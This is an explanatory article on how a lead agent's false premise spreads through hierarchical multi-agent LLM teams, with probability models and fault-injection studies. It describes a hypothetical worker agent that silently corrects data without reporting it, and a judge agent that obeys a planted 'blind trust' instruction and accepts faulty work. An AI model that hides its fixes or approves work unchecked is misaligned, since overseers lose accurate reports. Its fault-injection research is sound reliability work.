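# Error propagation from a lead agent in hierarchical multi-agent systems

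## How teams led by one agent work, and where the lead's mistake enters

In a hierarchical multi-agent system, a lead agent (also called an orchestrator, manager or supervisor) plans a job, assigns parts of it to worker agents (or subagents), and turns what they return into one result. Some systems add reviewer agents, which accept, reject or criticise a plan or a piece of work. Error propagation occurs when the lead makes a mistake and workers build on it, reviewers approve it, or a worker's objection to it never makes it into the answer. Having one agent in charge makes a team quick to coordinate, but it also means that a false belief held by the lead can reach every other agent at the start of the work.

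### Agents, context windows and harnesses

A language model takes in text and continues it. The text it can take in at one time, called its context window, includes the instructions, the conversation so far, any files it has opened, and the results of its searches. The window has a maximum size, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that everything a model does "depends on its context window". Apart from what the model learned in training, a fact outside the window has no effect on what it writes next.

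An agent is a model that acts in a loop. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The model writes a thought about what to do next, chooses an action such as running a program or searching the web, and receives an observation, which is the action's result. The agent adds the observation to its context and repeats the cycle until it determines that the task is complete or that it cannot go on.

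The harness is the software that runs this loop. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines it as having a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters and leaves the context window, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that a harness also organises several model or agent calls. Because the harness manages what enters a worker's context window, its settings partly determine, before any model runs, whether the worker has the information to spot a lead's mistake.

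When an agent's context window fills up, a crude harness cuts off the oldest text, and a better one compacts the history by replacing it with a summary. Zhu and colleagues warn that either method can drop a constraint the user stated early on, that the agent isn't notified of the loss, and that later steps then build on the faulty summary. A lead can pick up a false belief this way without reasoning badly.

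Full windows are also one reason to split a job. Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK* gives several more. A worker can read dozens of files in its own window and return only a short final message, which keeps the lead's window clear. A group of workers running at the same time takes only as long as its slowest member. A developer can also limit a worker's tools, for instance by letting a document reviewer read files but not edit them. Most of these benefits come from keeping the agents separate, which also prevents them from seeing each other's evidence.

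### One run of Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team of agents that answers research questions by searching the web and a user's documents. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500.

The lead first plans its approach and saves the plan to memory outside its context window, because the harness truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then decides how many workers to start. Its instructions specify one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Anthropic added these rules after early versions started 50 workers for simple questions.

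Next the lead writes a brief for each worker that defines the worker's task. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Short briefs worked poorly. For example, when the lead told its workers to "research the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

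The workers search in parallel, each in its own context window, and refine their queries as results come in. The lead then synthesizes their findings into one answer. If it finds gaps, it can start more workers or change its strategy. Finally, a separate citation agent matches the report's claims to passages in the sources. This is a useful check on attribution, but a report with correct citations can still answer the wrong question.

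In the 2025 version, the lead waited for each batch of workers to finish. It could not steer them while they ran, and they could not coordinate with each other. A worker that found a possible problem with its brief could therefore flag it only in its final report.

Anthropic reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to this extra token use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic gives no comparison at equal token budgets, so it is hard to tell how much of the 90.2% comes from having a lead and how much from using more tokens.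 The figures are also self-reported and cover models from mid-2025.

### Magentic-One's two ledgers

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft Research system that requires the lead agent to write down its beliefs. The lead, called the Orchestrator, directs four workers: one operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it.

The lead first fills in a task ledger with facts that the user gave or the lead has verified, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. It then adds a plan, which is a sequence of steps with a worker assigned to each. The plan is a hint, and no agent has to follow it exactly.

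While the work runs, the lead keeps a progress ledger by answering five questions on every turn:

- Has the team fully satisfied the request?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making forward progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent get?

A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. Once it passes 2, the lead stops, reflects on what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, and revises the task ledger and the plan. Every agent then clears its context and starts again from the new plan. When the lead decides the task is complete, or the team hits a limit on time or attempts, it reviews the full transcript and the ledger and writes a final answer or its best guess. These steps seem to help, since a simpler lead that only picked the next speaker did 31% worse on a set of multi-step assistant questions.

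The column for guesses helps by keeping the premises the lead lists there open to doubt. But a premise listed as a given fact is much less likely to be checked, because none of the five questions asks whether the listed facts are true. A team working quickly from a false one still counts as making progress, so the stall counter doesn't rise.

Workers may at least be able to look up the premise. *SentinelAgent* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in agent teams, describes Magentic-One's ledger as a shared memory that all the agents can access. Newer ledgers do not always record premises. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), on a team of agents for mathematical research, uses a ledger with four fields: an ID, a task description, an owner and a status. This ledger shows when a task has no owner, but it has no field for the assumptions behind the task.

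### Who approves the plan

One safeguard is to have someone approve a plan before the agents act on it. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a later system with the same kind of progress ledger, the user does this. The user and the lead work out the plan together, and the user must also approve any new plan the lead proposes partway through.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams, a feature of its coding agent that was still experimental and off by default in late October 2026. A worker that the lead starts in plan mode can read files but not change them until its plan is ready. It then sends the lead an approval request, which Claude Code approves as soon as it arrives, "without the lead reviewing it". An undated claudefa.st guide, *agent teams controls*, instead describes the lead applying the user's criteria to every plan it receives, but Anthropic's page is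 the better authority.

The worker's edits and commands still go through the normal permission system, and a developer can write scripts, called hooks, that block a worker from marking a task as complete. But the permission system doesn't check whether the plan behind an edit is right, and a hook catches only the problems its author anticipated.

### A sales report in the wrong currency

Suppose a lead agent has to produce a quarterly sales report. In the first message, the user mentions that each national office keeps its books in its own currency. After a long discussion of layout, the harness compacts the history, and the summary omits the remark about currencies. The lead then plans the report and writes "All amounts are in US dollars" in each of five briefs.

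The true sales are 2 million dollars in the United States, 1 million euros in Germany and 150 million yen in Japan. At round exchange rates of 1.10 dollars to the euro and 150 yen to the dollar, the total is 4.1 million dollars.

| Worker | Task in its brief | What else it sees | Evidence against "dollars" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Total the US orders | US order file, with a column headed "amount" | None, because the sentence is true here |
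| 2 | Total the German orders | German order file, same column, no currency sign | None, because the amounts look ordinary |
| 3 | Total the Japanese orders | Japanese order file, same column | An office desk priced at 45,000 |
| 4 | List the ten largest refunds | Refund file for all offices, with a currency column | Direct proof: entries marked USD, EUR and JPY |
| 5 | Draw charts and write the summary, once the others finish | Only the figures the lead passes on | Odd proportions between countries, at most |

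If every worker obeys its brief, the report shows sales of 153 million dollars, 98% of them in Japan. Most readers would catch that. The error is harder to catch if Worker 3 sees the price of the desk, infers that the amounts are in yen, converts them and returns "1 million dollars" without mentioning the conversion. The total is then 4 million dollars, which looks plausible but is 100,000 dollars short because the German euros are still counted as dollars. Worker 3's arithmetic was right, but its unreported fix removed the only symptom anyone downstream could have noticed. A challenge, meaning an explicit objection to the plan, would have given the lead a reason to ask about Germany too.

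### Down, past the reviewers, and up

The lead's mistake first reaches the workers through the plan and the briefs. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a worker in Claude Code ordinarily starts without the lead's conversation or the files the lead has read, and works from the message the lead writes. None of the five workers therefore sees the user's remark about currencies. Worker 2 is the hard case because its brief states the mistake as fact and its file contains nothing to check it against. However careful or capable it is, it can only ask how the lead knows. If workers 1 and 2 both return totals labelled in dollars, their agreement doesn't confirm the label, since both took it from the same sentence. A shared error occurs when several agents go wrong together because they share a brief, a model or a source.

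Some information reaches workers without going through the lead's brief. Most Claude Code workers load the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, so a line about currencies there would have reached them whatever the lead wrote. Claude Code can also start a fork, a worker that inherits the lead's whole conversation, and Anthropic now leaves this on by default. A fork has more of the facts it would need to object, but it also has the lead's assumptions. In the sales example, a fork started after the compaction would inherit a history missing the same remark. By default, workers can also start workers of their own, up to three layers below the main conversation, so they can copy the sentence about dollars into further briefs without ever having had the means to check it.

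The mistake can then get past the reviewers. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a fresh worker for an unbiased review because it does not inherit the assumptions or blind spots of the main conversation. But the lead usually writes the reviewer's brief too, and the brief can contain the same mistake. A reviewer told to check that the regional figures add up in US dollars can redo every sum, find them all correct and approve the report, even though US dollars were the wrong standard. Rubber-stamping is different because it means approving work without the scrutiny that could have found the fault. Claude Code's automatic approval of a worker's plan is a clear example.

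The last step is synthesis, when the lead combines the workers' reports. Suppose worker 4 does mention, near the end of its report, that the refund file lists three currencies. The lead receives only the report, not the file. Anthropic notes that the lead may summarise a worker's report in its own response unless the developer tells it to keep the wording. A lead that is already working in dollars could easily treat the remark as a detail about refunds and leave it out. Claude Code also adds a header to workers' reports, stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside carry no authority from the user. The header is probably worth having, because it guards against hostile text that a worker may have picked up from a web page, but it also leaves the lead free to dismiss a correct challenge. A worker in an agent team cannot take over as lead either, because Anthropic fixes the lead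 for the whole session.

Designs differ in how much information is lost at this step. Magentic-One's lead rereads the full transcript before it answers, so it would at least see worker 4's remark. For the Research system, Anthropic suggests that workers save certain results to files and give the lead only a reference, to avoid what it calls a "game of telephone". Worker 4's refund table could then reach the user with its currency column intact, even if the lead's summary never mentioned it.

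## Estimating how far a lead agent's mistake will spread

The false sentence about dollars in the sales report reached all five workers at once. It would reach the user unless a worker objected and the lead acted on the objection. A small probability model of these two steps gives a first estimate of the risk.

### A model with four numbers

Suppose the lead makes a mistake in the plan with probability q. It has n workers, and each one notices the mistake and objects with probability c. If at least one worker objects, the lead corrects the plan with probability a.

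A single worker misses the mistake with probability 1 − c. If the workers notice or miss it independently of each other, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − c)^n, so at least one objects with probability 1 − (1 − c)^n. The lead then corrects the plan with probability a(1 − (1 − c)^n). In all other cases the mistake stays, so the chance that a job goes wrong this way is

q(1 − a(1 − (1 − c)^n)).

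At the other extreme, the workers either all notice the mistake or all miss it, perhaps because they run on the same model and read the same brief. Five workers are then no better than one at catching it, and the chance is q(1 − ac).

Suppose a lead agent errs in 10% of jobs, each of its five workers has a 10% chance of objecting to the error, and the lead corrects the error in half of the jobs where anyone objects. If the workers object independently, the chance that nobody objects is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. At least one worker then objects in 41% of the bad jobs, the lead corrects half of those, and the error survives in 8.0% of all jobs. If the workers all notice or miss the error together, it survives in 9.5% of all jobs. If their objections are partly correlated, the rate falls between these two.

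| Workers (n) | Chance each objects (c) | Chance the lead accepts (a) | Mistake survives, independent workers | Mistake survives, workers who all notice or all miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10% | 50% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 10% | 50% | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 30% | 50% | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 100% | 5.9% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 30% | 100% | 1.7% | 7.0% |

Adding workers helps only if they notice mistakes independently. Even then, the error rate can't fall below q(1 − a), which is 5% here, because the lead ignores half of all objections no matter how many workers it has. Raising c and a together reduces errors most.

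The formula is optimistic in some ways. It gives every worker the same chance of noticing the mistake, but in the sales report workers 1 and 2 had no evidence against the word "dollars". If only the other three could object, at 10% each, the mistake would survive in 8.6% of jobs. Also, c must count only the objections that workers raise, so worker 3, which noticed the problem and converted its yen without mentioning it, adds nothing to c. The formula is pessimistic in assuming that the lead decides only once whether to accept objections. If it considered each worker's objection independently, the error rate would be q(1 − ac)^n, or 7.7%, which is only slightly lower.

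The model also leaves out false alarms, which are why a lead might reasonably reject objections. Suppose each worker wrongly objects to 2% of sound plans. Of every 100 jobs, 90 have a sound plan, and at least one of the five workers objects in about 9 of them. The other 10 have a bad plan, and a worker objects in about 4. So the plan was sound in roughly two out of three jobs with an objection. A lead that accepted every objection would lose time on those jobs and spoil some good plans. Asking workers for evidence with each objection seems better than asking the lead to accept more objections.

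### One error by the lead against several by the workers

Two hypothetical teams each have five workers, with each worker doing one part of a job. In the first team, the workers are perfect, but the lead errs in 2% of jobs and spoils every part. In the second, the lead is perfect, but each worker independently errs in 2% of jobs and spoils only its own part. Both teams spoil 0.1 parts per job on average.

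Over 1,000 jobs, though, the first team has about 20 bad jobs, each with all five parts wrong. The second has about 96, and about 92 of those have exactly one part wrong.

The second team does worse on some work. If one broken module stops a whole program from running, worker errors ruin 9.6% of jobs and lead errors only 2%. The ranking reverses when workers can check each other, for example when all five answer the same question and the lead takes the majority answer. Three or more independent workers go wrong together in fewer than 1 job in 10,000, so voting nearly eliminates failures caused by worker errors. Voting doesn't correct the lead's error, which still ruins 2% of jobs. The vote in those jobs is unanimous, so a user who treats agreement among workers as a sign of quality will be confident in a wrong answer.

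### What a lead can do about its workers' errors

A lead also catches mistakes, which is one of the main reasons to have one. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives a bound on how much this helps. Suppose n workers handle separate subtasks, each errs independently with probability p, and the job fails if any error reaches the final output. Banu defines the amplification factor as the team's failure probability divided by p.

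Without any checking, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is at most np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. Dividing by p gives an amplification of at most n. If a lead detects and stops a share d of the errors, each worker makes an error that the lead misses with probability p(1 − d), so the job fails with probability at most np(1 − d) and amplification is at most n(1 − d).

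In Banu's example, three agents write parts of a software change, each with a 10% error rate. With no reviewer, the change fails 27.1% of the time, an amplification of 2.71. A central reviewer that catches half of the errors lowers the failure rate to about 14.3%, an amplification of 1.43. Banu compares these results with published benchmark figures, which show an amplification of 17.2 without a lead and 4.4 with one, but warns against inferring n or d from them.

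The formula has no term for a mistake by the lead, so if d is 1, the predicted failure rate is zero. Suppose the lead in Banu's example also gets the plan wrong in 10% of jobs and nobody corrects it. The failure rate then rises from 14.3% to 22.8%. Even if the lead catches every worker's error, the team still fails in 10% of jobs, which is no better than one agent working alone.

The detection rate probably falls in those jobs too. In Banu's proof, the lead finds errors by comparing the workers' outputs with each other and with the original task breakdown. If the breakdown is wrong, output that follows it passes the comparison and a correct answer looks like an error. The lead may then replace the only correct output with a wrong one.

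### REPA: predicting the spread from local measurements

Both formulas treat an error as either passed on or not, but an agent may also repeat a false statement in part, soften it or build something new on it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that handles these cases, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

REPA starts from pairs of runs in which the agents answer a question normally and then again with an error planted in one agent's input. Another language model, the observer, reads both versions of each agent's input and output and scores how much they differ, from 0 to 1. It scores four kinds of difference: factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to sources, and irrelevance to the task.

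From many such pairs, Yu and colleagues fit two sets of coefficients for each agent. The first describes how changes in the messages an agent receives add up to a change in its whole input. The second describes how much of that change appears in its output. They fit the coefficients as matrices, so that a factual error in the input can predict a hallucination in the output, and they don't allow negative values.

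This simplified example uses invented numbers and one kind of error. A planted falsehood changes the lead's input by 0.6, and the lead passes on 80% of any change, so its brief changes by 0.48. Two workers read the brief and each passes on half, so each report changes by 0.24. The lead's final synthesis draws equally on both reports, so its input also changes by 0.24. If the lead passes on 90% of that, the answer changes by about 0.22. If the same falsehood is planted in only one worker's input, that worker's report changes by 0.30, the synthesis input by 0.15, and the answer by 0.135. The error at the lead does more damage, even though it passes through one more agent, because it reaches the answer through both workers.

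The full model does the same sum for every path in the team:

ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + W^L)MBz

Here z is the measured change where the error enters, B passes it to the receiving agents, M applies each agent's response, and W carries changes from one agent call to the next. The term W² covers all paths with two such steps, and L is the length of the longest path. C selects the final answer. If agents go back and forth, REPA treats each turn as a separate call, so every path is finite.

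Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, in six team designs that included a hierarchy, a chain, a debate and a mesh. The main questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers planted each error either in the input shared by all agents or in one agent's input. Averaged over the six designs, an error in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

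This is the closest REPA comes to measuring a lead's mistake, since a false premise copied into every brief also reaches every agent. The comparison is imperfect because Yu and colleagues put the false information in the task itself, where the agents had reason to trust it, and the agent that wrote the final answer could also receive it directly. The largest model was the most accurate in every design when there were no errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points in the teams. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the mesh's accuracy fell from 38% to 8%, while that of a design with a feedback loop fell only from 34% to 28%.

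REPA was good at predicting which conditions would be most affected. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.83 to 0.85 for the three models, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler regression directly from the planted error to the final answer. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.25 or 0.26.

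The same pattern appears in ErrPropBench-10, the benchmark Yu and colleagues built to cover more subjects. It has ten sets of 150 questions. Seven cover subjects such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire, and three come from existing collections of multi-step questions. Rank correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For questions about photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82, but the predicted sizes were off by 0.39 on average. A developer could reasonably use REPA to decide which of two designs is more exposed to a shared error, but not to estimate how many wrong answers to expect.

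Another weakness is that the older scoring method behind the prediction results was not fully blind, as Yu and colleagues concede. It gave the observer a description of the planted error but told it not to use the description as evidence. The researchers later compared their chosen observer, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 under a different method. They found good agreement on factual errors (0.87) and weaker agreement on hallucination (0.60), but acknowledge that this doesn't validate the earlier scores.

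REPA can also help decide where to intervene. Yu and colleagues switched off some agents' functions, which cut accuracy to about 17%, and then allowed one repair per job. Repairing the agent that REPA picked brought accuracy back to about 31%, almost the 32% of the intact team. A lead with a false belief is harder to spot than a switched-off agent, though, because its brief looks normal. In a separate test, giving retrieved documents to one agent chosen by REPA raised accuracy by 19 points on average and used 16% more tokens than no retrieval.

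### Huang and colleagues: which structures withstand a faulty worker

The best-known evidence in favour of hierarchies comes from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems and measured how much the team's score fell. Their main tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the exact drops are mostly of historical interest.

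The study used two methods to plant errors. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it still does its job but introduces mistakes that are hard to spot. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages, by default replacing 20% of the lines or sentences in every message with wrong ones. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 translations, and 80 judgments about which of two answers was better. Scores on each task range from 0 to 100.

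| Structure | Systems | Agent made faulty | Average drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater; the solver | 5.5 points |
| Flat, where agents talk back and forth | Camel, SPP | The assistant; the programmer | 10.5 points |
| Linear, where each agent hands on to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The code engineer; the coder | 23.7 points |

The third column matters most for estimating the effect of a lead's mistake. In all the main tests, Huang and colleagues corrupted an agent that did the work and left the judge or critic above it sound. They attribute the small drop in hierarchies to the higher-level agent's ability to see several versions of an answer and discard the bad one. This is a good reason to put a reliable agent above unreliable ones, but it doesn't show what happens when the top agent is unreliable.

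"Hierarchical" also means something narrower here than a lead that plans a job and writes briefs. In MAD, two agents debate the same question and a judge decides. The judge benefits from seeing two attempts at the whole problem, while the lead of the sales report got each national total from only one worker.

Hierarchies also lost the least with other models. With Llama 3.1 70B and AutoTransform, the hierarchical systems lost 9.2 points, the flat ones 37.8 and the linear ones 61.9. With AutoInject, the losses were 20.5, 40.2 and 35.1 points, respectively. Huang and colleagues also planted errors in two four-agent teams answering arithmetic questions. The score of a team with a leader and three workers fell from 36% to 30% or 28%, and the score of a team in which everyone talked to everyone fell from 28% to 20% or 16%. On 50 questions, these drops are 3 or 4 questions for the first team and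 4 or 6 for the second, which are too close to rank the teams.

#### Quiet errors

Faulty agents lowered programming scores the most, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic and about 5 each for translation and judging. Huang and colleagues also compared syntactic errors, which break the rules of a programming language, with semantic errors, where the code runs but does the wrong thing. Syntactic errors lowered the average programming score from 64.7 to 47.8, and semantic errors lowered it to 39.2. Self-collaboration, which runs its code through an external compiler, lost almost nothing to syntactic errors but nearly half its score to semantic ones.

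Larger errors sometimes did less harm. When one message in five was faulty, raising the share of wrong lines in those messages from 40% to 60% slightly improved the results of three of the six systems, apparently because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. REPA can't reproduce this because its coefficients are never negative, so it never predicts a smaller effect from a larger error. A lead's wrong premise is usually harder to notice, since it is one false sentence in an otherwise competent brief.

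Wording can also hide an error. In one example, the agents found a bug in a piece of code that had no comments, but accepted the same code after Huang and colleagues added a comment saying the bug had been corrected. This trick worked in all six systems. The statement "All amounts are in US dollars" could similarly lead a worker to accept a desk priced at 45,000.

#### The tests that did reach the top

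Huang and colleagues ran two smaller experiments on agents that direct others. In the first, they compared a faulty task-giver with a faulty worker in the same system, using the programming problems. Camel solved 25.3% of the problems with a faulty task-giver and 29.3% with a faulty worker. MetaGPT solved 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty coder. Huang and colleagues conclude that errors by the agents that assign tasks do more harm.

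The direction is plausible, but the gaps are small enough that each could easily be chance. With 164 problems, the standard error on a difference between two such scores is about 5 points. The comparison may also mix two ways of planting errors. The experiment is supposed to use AutoTransform throughout, but its two scores for faulty workers match, to the decimal, the scores that the appendix gives for AutoInject.

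The second experiment, in Appendix B.3, adds a faulty planner to AgentVerse and tests it on the 50 arithmetic questions. Each question is worth two percentage points, so the results are easier to judge as counts.

| Faulty agents | Correct out of 50, AutoInject | Correct out of 50, AutoTransform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14 | 14 |
| Solver | 10 | 8 |
| Solver and critic | 7 | 7 |
| Solver and planner | 6 | 1 |

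With AutoInject, accuracy fell to 12% with a faulty planner and 14% with a faulty critic, a meaningless difference of one question. With AutoTransform, it fell to 2% with a faulty planner and 14% with a faulty critic, a gap of six questions. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time, treating the two runs as separate samples. The AutoTransform result is therefore suggestive, and a repeat on a few hundred questions would settle it.

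Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to the planner's control over the team's direction, which lets a mistake in the plan spread until the team can't recover. Their experiment can't establish this, because every run with a faulty planner also had a faulty solver, so no agent was in a good position to notice a bad plan. The experiment did not include a run with only the planner corrupted, which would have measured how far the planner's mistakes spread on their own.

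#### The Challenger and the Inspector

Huang and colleagues also tested two remedies on programming problems in the two weaker structures, using Self-collaboration as the linear system and Camel as the flat one. The Challenger adds a paragraph to each agent's instructions that lets the agent question the messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, checks it for errors and corrects it.

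| Remedy in Self-collaboration | Programming score, no planted errors | Score under AutoTransform | Score under AutoInject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Together the remedies recovered 96.4% of the performance lost to AutoTransform. The Challenger's success is encouraging for anyone trying to raise c, because it required no new agent or information. The agents could already find the faults once their instructions allowed them to look. The Challenger also did little harm when there were no faults to find, lowering the score by 1.6 points, or about three problems.

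These results come from a favourable setting, because a tester can compare a coder's program with the problem statement and so has the evidence it needs to object. Permission to object would not have helped Worker 2, whose German figures were unlabelled. An Inspector that saw only the briefs would also have lacked the evidence to spot the currency mistake, but one that also saw the user's first message could have caught it immediately. Huang and colleagues did not test either remedy on a hierarchical system.

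### Moving the fault around the system

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in more places than earlier experiments had. It defined 15 kinds of fault and injected them by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs or misrouting messages. Using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, it tested MetaGPT on programming problems, Camel on simulated online shopping, and Table-Critic on questions about tables. In Table-Critic, a judge agent checks each answer and sends bad ones back for revision. The robustness score is the share of tasks a team solved without faults that it still solved after faults were injected.

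One of the faults is a plan that can't work, for instance because its steps depend on each other in a circle or it calls for a tool that doesn't exist. MetaGPT kept 56% of its solved tasks with GPT-5 and 44% with DeepSeek-V3, since each agent passes its work to the next and no later step repairs the plan. Table-Critic kept more than 89% with either model. Jia and colleagues attribute this to its loop of criticism and revision, which is probably right, although the two systems were also doing different tasks. A review loop may help less with the kind of mistake in the sales report, because a plan with a false premise can run smoothly to the end, while a plan with a missing tool tends to fail visibly.

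For that kind, a more relevant test is the one where Jia and colleagues deleted important details from messages. Camel, whose two agents pass information back and forth, still solved about 67% of the tasks it had solved without the fault. MetaGPT still solved more than 90%, because its agents share a pool of messages and can look up what the latest message leaves out. GPT-5 also used the pool to compare planted falsehoods with the original task, and it still solved 45% of its tasks under that fault, compared with 23% for DeepSeek-V3. In the model, the pool raises c by giving workers a source of information other than the lead.

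The damage was far worse when Jia and colleagues corrupted the agents' instructions. In the fault they call blind trust, they told one agent to accept another's output without checking it, then planted errors in that output. MetaGPT and Camel failed every task they had previously solved. Table-Critic, where the judge was the agent told to trust, still solved only 6% of such tasks with GPT-5 but 71% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5, the stronger model, followed the bad instruction, and in about 94% of its failed cases the judge accepted the faulty reasoning without starting a revision. DeepSeek-V3 often disobeyed the instruction and so still reached the correct answer.

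This matters for leads because a brief is also an instruction. Better models may be better at spotting a mistake but also more inclined to follow the lead's instructions, so c won't necessarily rise with each new generation. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and Jia and colleagues ran each task once, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

They also corrupted the user's request before any agent saw it, by adding requirements that contradict each other or by making the wording vague, so all the agents worked from the same flawed premise. MetaGPT kept at most 14% of its solved tasks, and even Table-Critic kept only 17% to 41%. This fits the REPA result that errors in a shared input do the most damage. In some runs an agent noticed the contradiction but could not ask the user about it. When messages were duplicated or misrouted instead, MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its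 solved tasks, because ordinary code filters out such messages before a model reads them.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies only faults in communication between agents. It plants the faults because many are too rare or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. Huang, Yu, Jia and their colleagues did not run the most direct experiment on a lead's mistake, which would be to plant one plausible false premise in a lead that otherwise works normally, then count how many workers object and how often the lead drops the premise.

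### Measuring the four numbers in a real team

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) helps fill the gap by tracing 95 ordinary failed runs from where an error began to where it showed. The median distance was five recorded steps. Most often, an agent formed a false belief about the task and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. For Magentic-One, the Microsoft system with the two ledgers, 90% of the runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it. The ledger or another part of the system detected trouble in 41% of the runs, but no effective response followed.

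In the model's terms, this team's main problem appears to be a rather than c. But all 95 runs ended in failure, so the sample excludes any run in which a detected problem was successfully repaired. This would make a look low even in a team whose lead usually listened. Estimating a also requires data from successful runs.

A developer can use fault injection to estimate a, the probability that the lead corrects a faulty plan after at least one worker objects. The developer plants a false premise in the lead's plan in each of, say, 60 jobs with known answers, and records every worker's objection and the lead's response. If at least one worker objects in 24 jobs and the lead corrects the plan in 12 of those, a is about 0.5, with a wide margin of error because it rests on only 24 cases. The developer has to measure q, the rate of lead errors, on jobs without planted faults.

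The same records show how independent the workers are. Suppose each of the five workers objects in 6 of the 60 jobs, so c is 10%. If they notice mistakes independently, about 25 jobs should have at least one objection. If they all notice the same mistakes, only 6 will. A count near 6 means that adding more workers of the same kind would waste money, and that the team needs workers with different evidence. The test should include mistakes that are hard to notice, like a wrong currency, as well as obvious ones, like missing tools and circular plans. Otherwise, a team that catches only obvious mistakes would get a value of c that is too high.

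## Deciding whether to appoint a lead and how much authority to give it

A developer can build a team without a lead, or appoint one and choose its powers. The developer can separately allow the lead to divide the job, send work back for revision, and overrule its workers when it writes the answer. Experiments have reached opposite conclusions about whether a lead helps, partly because the leads they tested had different powers.

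### Three views of a lead's authority

The main argument for a lead is that it can catch workers' errors before they reach the user. If five workers never see each other's results and a program joins their reports, every mistake stays in the final report. A lead that reads all five reports can notice that two of them contradict each other, find out which is wrong and drop it. It can also settle disputes that the workers would otherwise continue. The tests by Huang and colleagues support this argument, because a faulty worker reduced performance least in hierarchies.

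Critics reply that authority makes language models' work worse. Most chat models learn partly from human ratings, and models trained this way tend to give in to whoever corrects them, a habit researchers call sycophancy. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) point out that a manager's instruction not only assigns a task but also changes how the worker writes. A worker told that its report is inadequate may soften every claim without finding out what was wrong. If the lead's complaint is mistaken, sycophancy also makes the worker less likely to object, which lowers c.

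Both sides may also be right about different kinds of work. When a coder's program fails a test, the lead can reject the program and point to the failure, which gives the coder something definite to fix. But when a lead finds a market analysis too shallow, it can offer only an opinion, and the worker can do little except try to please it. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work, and harms it otherwise. This fits the evidence best, but only if "verify" means that the agents have something to check against while they work, since a benchmark can have an answer key that no agent ever sees.

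### Why a hierarchy agrees quickly and can get stuck

Organisation theorists have studied the same choice in human firms. *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation* (Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam, 2022) simulates groups of learning agents that influence each other's beliefs and must search for a good course of action while coordinating on it.

In Agachan and colleagues' summary of the theory, the similarity and resolution of a group's beliefs both matter. Similarity is how alike the members' beliefs become, and resolution is how sharp and decisive those beliefs are. A flat group, in which everyone influences everyone equally, reaches high similarity but low resolution because its members settle on a vague average. A hierarchy, anchored by a leader whose belief stays fixed, reaches high similarity and high resolution.

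An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Five agents must choose between plans A and B. The team earns 6 points if all five follow A, 10 if all five follow B, and nothing if they split. At the start, the five agents put the chance that A is the better plan at 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% respectively.

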